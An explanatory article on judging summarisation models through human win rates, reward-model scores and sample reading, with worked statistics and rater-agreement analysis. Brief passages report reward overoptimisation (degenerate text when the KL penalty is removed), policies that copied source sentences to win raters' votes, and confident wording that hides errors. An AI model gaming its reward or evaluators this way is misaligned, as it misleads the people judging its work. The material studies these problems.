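# Human win rates, reward scores and sample reading in the evaluation of summarisation models

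## What are the three ways of judging a summarisation model?

A summarisation model is a language model that writes a short version of a longer text, such as a news article or a forum post. Since 2019 several research groups have trained such models on human preferences. People choose the best of several summaries, and the developers use those choices to train the model to write the kind of summary that people prefer. Researchers then need to evaluate the model to find out whether the training worked.

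Researchers commonly judge a summarisation model by its win rate, its reward score or a reading of sample outputs. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which human raters prefer the model's summary to a stated baseline summary of the same text. The baseline may come from a person, an earlier model or a rival model. The *reward score* is the number that a second model, trained on human comparisons, gives a summary, or the average of that number over a test set. In *sample reading*, a researcher reads some of the outputs without a formal scoring scheme. Of the three, the win rate most closely measures what the training is meant to achieve, but it is also the most expensive.

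### Why a summary has no single right answer

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post that shows the difficulty. A 20-year-old woman has two jobs, and both employers set their schedules weekly. She forgot to give one boss her hours at the other job, so the boss left her off the schedule for the week. This boss often says that employees should be scared of her. It is Sunday, the boss has the day off, and the woman wants to know how to redeem herself.

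A summary of about forty tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) cannot hold all of that. The writer has to decide whether the frightening boss matters more than the second job, and two sensible people may decide differently. Raters face the same difficulty. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), each summary usually has some defect, and the rater must weigh missing content against, say, a clumsy sentence. When these researchers picked the best of four summaries themselves, any two of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Stiennon and colleagues report a case in which raters compared two summaries of a post about a bride anxious over dress shopping. One summary contained an inaccuracy, and the other was accurate but missed most of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate one and three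 chose the other.

For years, researchers usually judged summaries by counting words. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of measures that compare a machine's summary with one or more human-written reference summaries. These measures count the single words, runs of consecutive words (n-grams) or pairs of words that the machine's summary shares with the references, and more overlap gives a higher score.

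The post about the boss shows what such a count can miss. The woman's own summary serves as the reference. A model trained on preferences wrote that she forgot to hand over her schedule, "so I was not scheduled this week", and asked how to redeem herself. A model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries wrote "now I have been scheduled for the wrong week", which is false. A count of single words matches 15 of the reference's 33 words in the first summary and 11 in the second, so the better summary scores higher. But removing the word "not" from the first summary makes it state the opposite of what happened, and lowers its count only from 15 to 14.

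*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. Averaged over many articles, ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly reliably, as earlier work had found. For single summaries, its rank correlation with the ratings stayed below 0.3, and only about 40% of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were also rated good by people. ROUGE also becomes less useful as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs drawn from their imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, of pairs from their preference-trained model.

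### How preference training works

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a line or two. They removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader can follow, and dropped posts of more than 512 tokens. To reduce the effect of length on the comparisons, they also kept only posts whose reference summary had between 24 and 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for validation. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, a narrow range of what people summarise. The more usual dataset, a set of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, had a different weakness. Raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, so a model could do well by copying those sentences.

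Training starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The researchers first fine-tune it to reproduce the reference summaries, which produces the supervised model. The objective in this step is the likelihood of human-written text, which does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different choice of synonym. The supervised model also imitates poor reference summaries along with good ones.

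In human comparisons, a rater reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better one. The summaries come from several sources, including the supervised model, later versions of the model in training, and the reference summaries. OpenAI, which ran the project, hired about 80 contractors for this work and paid them by the hour rather than per summary.

The researchers train the reward model on these choices. It starts as a copy of the supervised model, with an added output that gives a single score for a post and its summary. Training adjusts the model until the summary that raters chose tends to score higher. The difference between two summaries' scores is the predicted log odds that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 0.7 means odds of about two to one. The researchers shift the scores so that the reference summaries average zero.

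In the last stage the reward model takes the raters' place. The model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes a summary of a post, and receives a reward for the whole text. A reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) then adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded summaries become more likely. The main runs went through a million such rounds. This is the full reward:

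R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the post, y is the summary and r(x, y) is the reward score. The policy would write y for x with probability π(y|x), and the supervised model would do so with probability π₀(y|x). The constant β sets the weight of the second term.

The term r(x, y) pulls the policy towards summaries that score well. The other term lowers the reward when the policy is more likely than the supervised model to write the summary. The average log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the supervised model's, so researchers call this term the KL penalty. In the main runs β was 0.05, and the larger of the two final policies ended at a divergence of 14, so the average deduction was 0.7 points. A log ratio of 14 means that the policy was about 1.2 million times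 as likely as the supervised model to write a typical one of its summaries, which is a factor of about 1.4 per token over forty tokens.

The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of output, because the ratio rises as probability concentrates there. It also keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. Further from that text, a high score may be a poor guide to quality, and quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test where the policy continued passages of fiction and an automatic classifier rewarded cheerful text. The policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

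In principle, researchers then repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's summaries and retraining the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their process was less orderly. They chose which models to sample from as they went, and trained each new reward model on all the comparisons they had by then.

### What each measure returns for the same post

To measure a win rate against the supervised model, a rater reads a post and both models' summaries, then votes for the better summary. For the post about the woman and her boss, raters on the project had scored each summary separately for overall quality. They gave the preference-trained model's summary 5 out of 7 and the supervised model's 3, so the preference-trained model would very probably get the vote, which would count as one win. The win rate is the percentage of such votes it wins over several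 hundred posts.

The reward model gives each summary a score. In an invented example, the preference-trained model's summary scores 0.9, above the average reference summary, and the supervised model's scores −0.3, below it. The gap of 1.2 predicts that about 77% of raters would choose the first summary, but the scores don't show what is wrong with the second.

A researcher who reads the two summaries might write: "The second one gets a fact wrong. The boss left her off the schedule altogether, rather than scheduling her for the wrong week. Neither mentions that she is afraid of the boss, though her own summary does." By reading the samples, the researcher can identify the specific error and an omission that both models share, which a vote between them could not reveal. This reading does not show how often either fault occurs.

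The costs differ as much as the results:

- For a win rate, Ziegler and colleagues had three people judge the summaries of each of 1,024 texts, which makes more than 3,000 paid judgements for every pair of models they compared.
- A reward score needs only a moment of computing per summary and no raters at all, once somebody has paid for the reward model, which in the 2020 project meant about 65,000 comparisons and thousands of hours of raters' time.
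- Sample reading takes one researcher and as many minutes or hours as he or she will give it.

### Where the method came from

Böhm and colleagues were among the first to train a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings. They fitted a reward model to crowd workers' scores for summaries of 500 news articles, then trained one system twice, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. In a small test, three people rated the results on 20 articles. The version trained with the learned reward got the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version on 15%, although the ROUGE version had higher ROUGE scores. The researchers also read samples to tune another of their systems. They gave it a small bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences, and set the size of the bonus by looking over the summaries that different values produced.

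In the same month Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published the version with a large pretrained language model and the KL penalty. They collected 60,000 comparisons for each summarisation task and updated the reward model continuously while the policy trained. The resulting policies were what they called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Raters liked these summaries very much, but the researchers did not, and concluded that the raters had a different notion of quality from their own. They suspected that some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

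The 2020 project was largely a response to that result. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often raters and researchers agreed. They also used bigger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries more than half the time at both sizes.

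### How reward models relate to evaluation metrics now

A reward model and an automatic metric such as ROUGE both take similar input, a text to be judged, and return a score. Before researchers trained reward models on human choices, they often used metrics as the reward. Yet Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, found that research on the two has become largely separate fields, with different terms for the same methods. In his sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10% of citations were from one field to the other.

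He argues that this hurts both sides, and offers a small test from translation. On the harder part of a benchmark built for reward models, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters identified the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. The metric did clearly worse on translations into English, so the result doesn't justify going back to metrics, but it does suggest that people who build reward models should at least try existing metrics.

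Böhm and colleagues pointed out that a good reward need not be a good metric. A reward has to distinguish the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones, and it can be designed for a single task, whereas a metric should rank summaries at every level of quality and work for different kinds of summary and text.

Gehrmann also criticises the 2020 work for comparing the reward model with ROUGE and a few simple measures such as length, but not with newer metrics that compare meaning instead of words. The reward model therefore outperformed only weak measures. Böhm and colleagues had compared their learned reward with somewhat stronger metrics on news articles, including some that compare numerical representations of the sentences' meaning. The best of those reached a rank correlation of 0.33 with human ratings, and the learned reward reached 0.51.

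## What does a human preference win rate measure?

A win rate is the number of wins divided by the number of comparisons, so a model that wins 300 of 500 comparisons with the reference summaries has a win rate of 60% against them.

This percentage estimates a probability. Suppose a rater reads a randomly chosen post with one summary from the model and one from the baseline. The win rate estimates how likely the rater is to choose the model's summary. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines it as an average of this form:

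W = E_x E_{a∼A, b∼B} [ P(rater prefers a to b | x) ]

Here x is a post, a is a summary from model A, and b is a summary from the baseline B. The first E is an average over posts, and the second is an average over the summaries that A and B might write. The second average matters because a language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can write many summaries of one post. For their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, because the models did better that way. This gave one summary per post, and their win rates describe only that summary.

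A 60% win rate can mean that the model is clearly better on 60% of posts and clearly worse on the rest, or that raters split 60 to 40 on every post. One vote per post is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Defining a win rate requires no theory of how people choose, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that researchers can estimate one without assuming that each output has a hidden quality score. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that a win rate against a stated source of outputs is the only kind of evaluation that rests on preference data alone. Other measures, such as the share of a fixed set of pairs that a model ranks correctly, can depend on outputs that the model would rarely generate.

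### Ties, order and hidden labels

Raters sometimes find two summaries equally good. Suppose a model wins 240 of 500 comparisons with a baseline, loses 160 and ties 100. Its win rate is 58% if each tie counts as half a win, 60% if the researchers drop the ties, and 48% if they divide the wins by all 500 comparisons. Counting ties as half-wins is a common choice, and *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) both do so. With half-wins, 50% always means the model and its baseline are level. If the wins are divided by all comparisons, a model can be ahead of its baseline and still score below 50%, as in this example.

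Raters should not know which model wrote which summary, since they might favour the one they expect to be better. The raters in the 2020 project compared a "summary A" with a "summary B". The order of the summaries also matters. If people choose the first of two equally good summaries 55% of the time, a model whose summaries always come first will have a 55% win rate against a copy of itself. *SFT-TA* (2025), an evaluation of systems that sort text into themes, put the two outputs in random order so that this bias would average out over many pairs. The study of AI-like writing style collected judgements of each pair in both orders, which balances the bias within every pair but needs twice as many judgements. Both studies used language models as judges.

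### How precise is a win rate?

A win rate from a limited number of comparisons will differ somewhat from the true probability. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

SE = √( w(1 − w) / n )

The standard error of a win rate is √(w(1 − w) / n), where w is the win rate as a fraction and n is the number of comparisons. For a 60% win rate over 500 comparisons, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points, in each direction, so it runs from roughly 56% to 64%. The interval excludes 50%, so the researchers can be fairly confident that raters prefer the model to the baseline.

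Stiennon and colleagues draw their error bars at one standard error, so a reader has to roughly double them to get a 95% interval.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Three raters who judge the same two summaries provide less information than three raters who judge different posts, because a plainly bad summary will lose all three votes. If researchers collect three votes on each of 500 posts and treat them as 1,500 independent comparisons, they get an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points. The correct interval is between plus or minus 2.5 and 4.3 points.

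The formula also works badly for small samples and extreme results. If a model wins 19 of 20 comparisons, the formula gives an interval of 95% plus or minus 9.6 points, which extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, which *SFT-TA* uses, avoids this problem and gives about 76% to 99%. Counting ties as half-wins makes results vary less from one comparison to the next, so the formula slightly overstates the error. In the example with 100 ties, the standard error is 2.0 points rather than 2.2.

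### The 2020 result and its baseline

Stiennon and colleagues trained two policies on human preferences. The smaller one, with 1.3 billion parameters, won against the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

If each figure came from 500 comparisons and the two evaluations were independent, the standard error of the 18-point difference would be about 3.1 points. But when both models summarise the same posts, a poor reference summary tends to give both of them a win, so their results are positively correlated and the standard error is smaller. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that comparing two models on shared prompts calls for a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the two results on each prompt.

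The supervised model learned to imitate the reference summaries, and even a perfect imitator would win only half of its comparisons with them, which makes its 43% less surprising. The preference-trained policy also used tens of thousands of human judgements that the supervised model didn't. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would also have included a supervised model trained on good summaries that took raters a similar amount of time to write, but they found this too expensive. The result therefore shows that preference training beat imitation of summaries written by Reddit users, but not that it is a better use of money than paying people to write better examples.

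Both percentages are relative to one baseline, and a weak baseline can make a mediocre model look good. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, raters gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer, which explains part of the gap, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length. The researchers examined 20 reference summaries, from a sample of 143, that raters had scored at least three points below the opening sentences. Thirteen left out a key point, probably because the news sites had written them for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. A model could get a high win rate against such references just by avoiding these two faults.

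Readers can't compare win rates from different papers unless the baselines and the judging procedure match. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* gives this warning about its own figures, which come from a standard benchmark but use reference outputs that differ from the public leaderboard's.

### What a win rate leaves out about size

A win rate measures how often people prefer a model's summaries to a baseline's, but not by how much. Suppose that, on a 7-point scale, a model's summaries score one point higher than the baseline's on six posts out of ten and three points lower on the other four. The model's win rate is 60%, but its summaries score 0.6 points lower on average.

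The votes from 2020 varied widely in strength. Raters used a 9-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, drew 5,000 of these comparisons at random. Raters had judged the chosen summary "possibly" better in 26% of them, "likely" better in 25%, "very likely" in 19% and "definitely" in 30%. A win rate alone counts all of these equally. A rater can be certain of a small difference, so confidence doesn't directly measure its size, but separate quality ratings show a similar spread. Hu and colleagues also paired Reddit summaries that had received different overall ratings. Of these 2,058 pairs, 39% were one point apart and 16% were four or more points apart.

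One remedy is to report an average difference next to the win rate. The study of AI-like writing style does this by collecting a 1-to-5 score for each text together with the vote.

### Separating quality from length

Longer summaries can include more of the post, and raters tend to prefer summaries that do. The preference-trained policies in 2020 learned to write close to the length limit, so some of their advantage may have come from length alone.

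Stiennon and colleagues estimated this effect with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. They gave it the identities of the two policies and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Such a model can take this form:

log[ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = aᵢ − aⱼ + b · log(Lᵢ / Lⱼ)

The left side is the log odds that raters prefer policy i's summary to policy j's. The terms aᵢ and aⱼ measure how much raters like each policy apart from length, Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the summaries' lengths, and b measures how strongly extra length increases raters' preference for a summary. After fitting the regression to the comparisons, the researchers set the log ratio of the lengths to zero to predict the win rate for summaries of equal length.

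Correcting for summary length lowered the preference-trained models' win rates against the reference summaries by about 5 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from about 70% to about 65%, so raters would still have preferred its summaries by almost two to one. Length also accounted for about a third of this model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

If a longer summary is better because its extra words add important information, correcting for length removes part of that improvement from the win rate. Hu and colleagues found that very short Reddit summaries were among the least popular, but short summaries also tended to cover little of the post, so it is hard to tell whether raters disliked the brevity or the missing content. The right length depends on what the reader needs, so the comparisons alone can't determine it. It therefore makes sense to report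 both the corrected and uncorrected win rates.

Later benchmarks have also corrected for length. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares models' answers to 805 prompts, with a language model as the judge. According to the Thai-English translation study, the benchmark's regression includes the length difference and the difficulty of each prompt, and the length difference is then set to zero to give a length-controlled win rate. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* warns that the standard error reported for this win rate, at most 0.26 in that study, reflects only how well the regression fits. It omits the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which makes small differences between models look far more certain than they are.

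### From win rates to a ranking

With five models there are ten possible pairs, and so ten win rates. Researchers often combine them into one ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is also common in sport. It gives each model a single strength s, and the difference between two strengths fixes the odds:

log[ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = sᵢ − sⱼ

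Researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model by choosing the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. They can then use those strengths to predict the result between two summarisation models that raters have never compared. The 1.3B policy's 61% win rate against the references corresponds to odds of 1.56 to one, and the larger supervised model's 43% to odds of 0.75 to one. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 2.1 to one, so Bradley-Terry predicts that raters would prefer the small policy to the large supervised model about 67% of the time.

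This prediction assumes that one number per model is enough. Suppose a third of raters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit makes the three models equally strong and predicts 50% for every pair. The fit always produces a ranking, even when the preferences don't support one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that in such cases the fit returns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences in KL divergence.

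Very similar models may cause a different problem. If two summaries are identical except that one gets a name wrong, almost every rater will choose the correct one. But the two might do about equally well against a third summary in a completely different style, because that choice depends mostly on taste. From those results, a reader would wrongly expect a nearly even match between the first two.

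Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, mainly using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The title refers to Luce's choice axiom, a 1959 principle that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. They multiplied the log odds in the Bradley-Terry formula by k, giving k(sᵢ − sⱼ). For unrelated models k is 1, and a k above 1 means the votes are more one-sided than the models' strengths imply. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%.

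The researchers sorted the pairs by how closely the models were related before looking at any votes. Closer relatives had larger multipliers, up to 1.37 for two versions of one model. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the 8-billion-parameter version, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the overall ranking, because most votes are between unrelated models. But a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one is comparing close relatives, and Bradley-Terry gets those comparisons wrong.

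Bakshi and colleagues then applied the idea to the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. After exclusions, there were 177,467 comparisons covering 21,462 posts. These data let them examine an even closer relationship, between two summaries from the same policy. They gave every summary its own hidden quality, because a policy whose summaries vary widely in quality would otherwise seem to produce unusually decisive votes. They also allowed for differences between raters and for any preference for the summary shown first.

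| Kind of pair | k, Arena votes 2023–24 (95% interval) | k, 2020 summary comparisons (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from one policy | – | 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24) |
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.12) |
| Two sizes of one model | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98) |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | – |
| Unrelated models or families | 1 (by definition) | 1.04 (0.97 to 1.14) |

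In the summary data, the multiplier k is 1 by definition when a human-written summary is compared with a model's. For two summaries from the same policy, k is 1.17, which would turn a predicted 60% into about 62%. This is in line with the Arena result, but Bakshi and colleagues call it inconclusive. When they fitted the two parts of the data separately, k fell to 1.02 in one and 1.08 in the other, and neither was clearly different from 1. Among pairs of model-written summaries, votes became less decisive as the texts became more alike in meaning, which is the reverse of the Arena pattern. Raters were also less confident about pairs from one policy than the estimated difference in quality would predict.

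There is good evidence that Bradley-Terry misjudges related chat models, but no clear evidence that it does so for summaries. Either way, researchers can avoid the problem by having raters compare the two models directly. In simulations based on the Arena data, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes gave the win rate between two related models to within 3 points. With indirect votes, the estimate stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes they used.

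### What ratings add to comparisons

A comparison gives the same result whether both summaries are excellent or both are poor. To learn more about the summaries themselves, Stiennon and colleagues also had raters score them from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- Coverage is how much of the post's important information the summary contains.
- Accuracy is whether its statements match the post. A summary with any statement, however small, that the post doesn't support could get at most 5.
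- Coherence is how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- Overall quality is how well it represents the post, taking in the other three and anything else the rater thinks important.

The preference-trained models scored higher than the supervised models on all four qualities, with the largest gain in coverage. That fits the evidence about length, since a longer summary can include more of the post's facts. Every model scored well on coherence, so the models differed little on that quality.

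Raters gave the top overall score of 7 to 45% of summaries from the 6.7B preference-trained model, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the human-written references. A win over the references therefore meant beating a modest standard, and raters still saw room for improvement in more than half of the best model's summaries.

Ratings were also more practical for the news articles. The preference-trained model had learned from Reddit posts and wrote news summaries averaging about 175 characters, compared with 316 for T5, a Google model that other researchers had trained on news summaries. Because the lengths overlapped so little, people choosing between the two models' summaries would largely have been choosing by length. The researchers collected ratings, which averaged 5.25 for their model and 5.92 for T5, and looked at how each model's scores changed with length.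 At similar lengths, their model nearly matched T5.

The drawback of a rating scale is that each rater has to decide what a 5 means, and two raters may decide differently. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research that found choosing between two outputs takes less mental effort than rating each one. An average rating also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, although a reader may care much more about one than the other.

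## How reliable are the raters, and what do their preferences leave out?

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these win rates worrying because the policy, one of their "smart copiers", took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. A summary that just repeated the first three sentences of the text beat the references on 97% of posts and 89% of articles, and it beat the trained policy on 55% and 60%.

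The raters had instructions to mark down inaccurate summaries but none about copying. Since a copied sentence is usually true, they had some reason to favour summaries that copied. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. But they did not think accuracy could explain such large wins over summaries written by people, so they suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copied text.

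Quality control failed to catch this. Scale, the company that supplied the raters, mixed in test comparisons on which several trusted raters had agreed. The summaries in these tests came from the original language model, so the tests looked less and less like the real comparisons as the policy changed. The reward model was also continuously learning from new votes, so it might already have trained on some of a careless rater's votes by the time Scale identified that rater.

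Raters may also have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. When asked to pick the best of four Reddit summaries, two raters made the same choice 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. (The paper's text gives 46% for raters and researchers, but its table assigns that figure to pairs of raters.) The margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance.

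### How the 2020 project trained its raters

Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgement as the standard for a good summary, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. The researchers first compared many summaries, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and used what they learned to write the instructions. New raters then did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

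As training continued, between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they differed from others. Raters could discuss difficult comparisons in the chat room, at office hours or with a researcher by video. The researchers dismissed the raters who performed worst.

Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. Someone who has already read the post can fill in whatever a vague summary leaves out, and may not notice that it is vague. The researchers found that this step revealed ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed.

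Raters' standards can shift as they gain experience. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between the supervised model and the references in most batches. The share of votes for each stayed about the same throughout the project.

On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Researchers had judged this subset of the data most often. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference is too small to show that raters matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. Both figures exclude comparisons that either person called a tie, which probably makes agreement look higher.

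Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In the votes used to calculate the published win rates, raters agreed 73% of the time both with researchers and with each other.

### What disagreement does to a win rate

Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, and that each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

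P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Agreement of 73% gives an e of about 0.16. Now suppose that a model's summaries really are better than the baseline's on a share w of the posts. The model gets a vote when its summary is better and the rater is right, or when its summary is worse and the rater is wrong:

observed win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + w(1 − 2e)

If the true win rate w is 70% and the error rate e is 0.16, the observed win rate is about 64%. Errors of this kind leave the observed rate about two thirds as far from 50% as the true rate, but they don't change which model is ahead. Correcting for them would raise the 1.3B policy's win rate against the references from 61% to 66%, and lower the larger supervised model's from 43% to 40%. Because the errors shrink the lead, researchers also need a little over twice as many comparisons to detect it with the same confidence.

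Collecting several votes on the same pair can cancel out some of the errors. On a subset of the training data, the majority vote of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. If raters and researchers make independent errors at the same rate, agreement of 72% implies an error rate of about 17%. A majority of three would then be wrong about 7.5% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time, which is close to the observed 77%. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which raters voted at random, majority votes would not have helped at all. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one vote per pair, because they preferred to cover more pairs.

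The calculation treats every difference of taste as an error, but careful readers may disagree about whether a summary should mention a frightening boss or a second job without either side being wrong. If all the disagreement were of this kind, the 1.3B policy's 61% would need no correction, since it would be the share of readers' choices that went to the policy. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the pair, but about 95% of the time where they had discussed the comparisons, which suggests a mixture of errors and taste. Discussion can reveal overlooked mistakes, but it can also lead people to adopt the same taste. It therefore seems reasonable to treat 61% and 66% as the ends of a range.

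Preferences also depend on who the raters are. Of the 21 who answered an optional survey in 2020, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was 60 or older. Stiennon and colleagues thought researchers could reasonably set the standard for summaries, but for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, they recommended hiring raters from the groups the model will affect.

### How much do false statements count?

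Extra votes can't correct a mistake that most raters make. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for such mistakes by testing which errors a single quality score reflects. They used 900 texts by four language models and human writers, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score.

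Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt, such as a summary changing the facts of an article, had a much smaller effect. Four other kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

The error marks also came from crowd workers, who probably missed many false statements. A regression on incomplete marks tends to understate how much an error matters to people who notice it. But an error that raters don't notice can't lower a score, so a summary with false statements can still score well.

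Asking about accuracy separately only partly solves the problem. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though being off-topic doesn't make a text less accurate. A poor overall impression apparently affected the more specific judgements. The same could have happened with the accuracy ratings in 2020, although those raters had much more training.

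*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) shows that two models that summarise Reddit posts can have similar win rates and still differ in accuracy. The researchers trained two versions of a supervised model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. One version learned from the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. For the other, the researchers made pairs without human judgements, treating a high-probability summary as the preferred one and a very random sample from the same model as the rejected one.

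The version trained without human votes won 50.3% of 5,962 comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, which is a draw. But it scored higher on two automatic measures of whether a summary's statements match the post, with 86.8 against 82.6 on AlignScore and 59.4 against 54.1 on FactCC. When both models used beam search, which extends several partial summaries at once and returns the most probable one, the version without human votes won only 47.3% of comparisons, but its lead on FactCC grew to 72.1 against 61.7.

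A third policy, trained with PPO (the algorithm used in 2020) on the human comparisons, scored 75.9 on AlignScore, below the supervised model's 83.5. Yet in 2020, raters had judged the preference-trained models more accurate than the supervised ones. The raters may have missed errors that AlignScore detects, but the two results come from different models, and AlignScore has its own weaknesses. When Choi and colleagues repeated their method over several rounds, the model copied more and more of the post and its consistency scores rose. Some of the advantage on these measures may therefore come from the same copying that the researchers disliked in 2019.

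People did respond to large differences in consistency. In a small test, Choi and colleagues chose 100 posts for which one version's summary had an AlignScore above 0.5 and the other's was at or below 0.5. Human judges preferred the higher-scoring summary in 69 cases. But a model can still make up for lower accuracy with other qualities, and the win rate will not show that it has done so.

### Confident wording and hidden errors

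Hosking and colleagues suspected that people trust a text more when it sounds confident. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors in the output. To estimate the real error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

Crowd workers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, especially in the assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68, but this doesn't show which causes which, since a good answer may sound more confident. The comparison of error rates is better evidence, although it relies on judgements by researchers who knew what they were looking for.

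If raters reward a confident tone, preference training could teach a model to adopt one. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large number of human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call the finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

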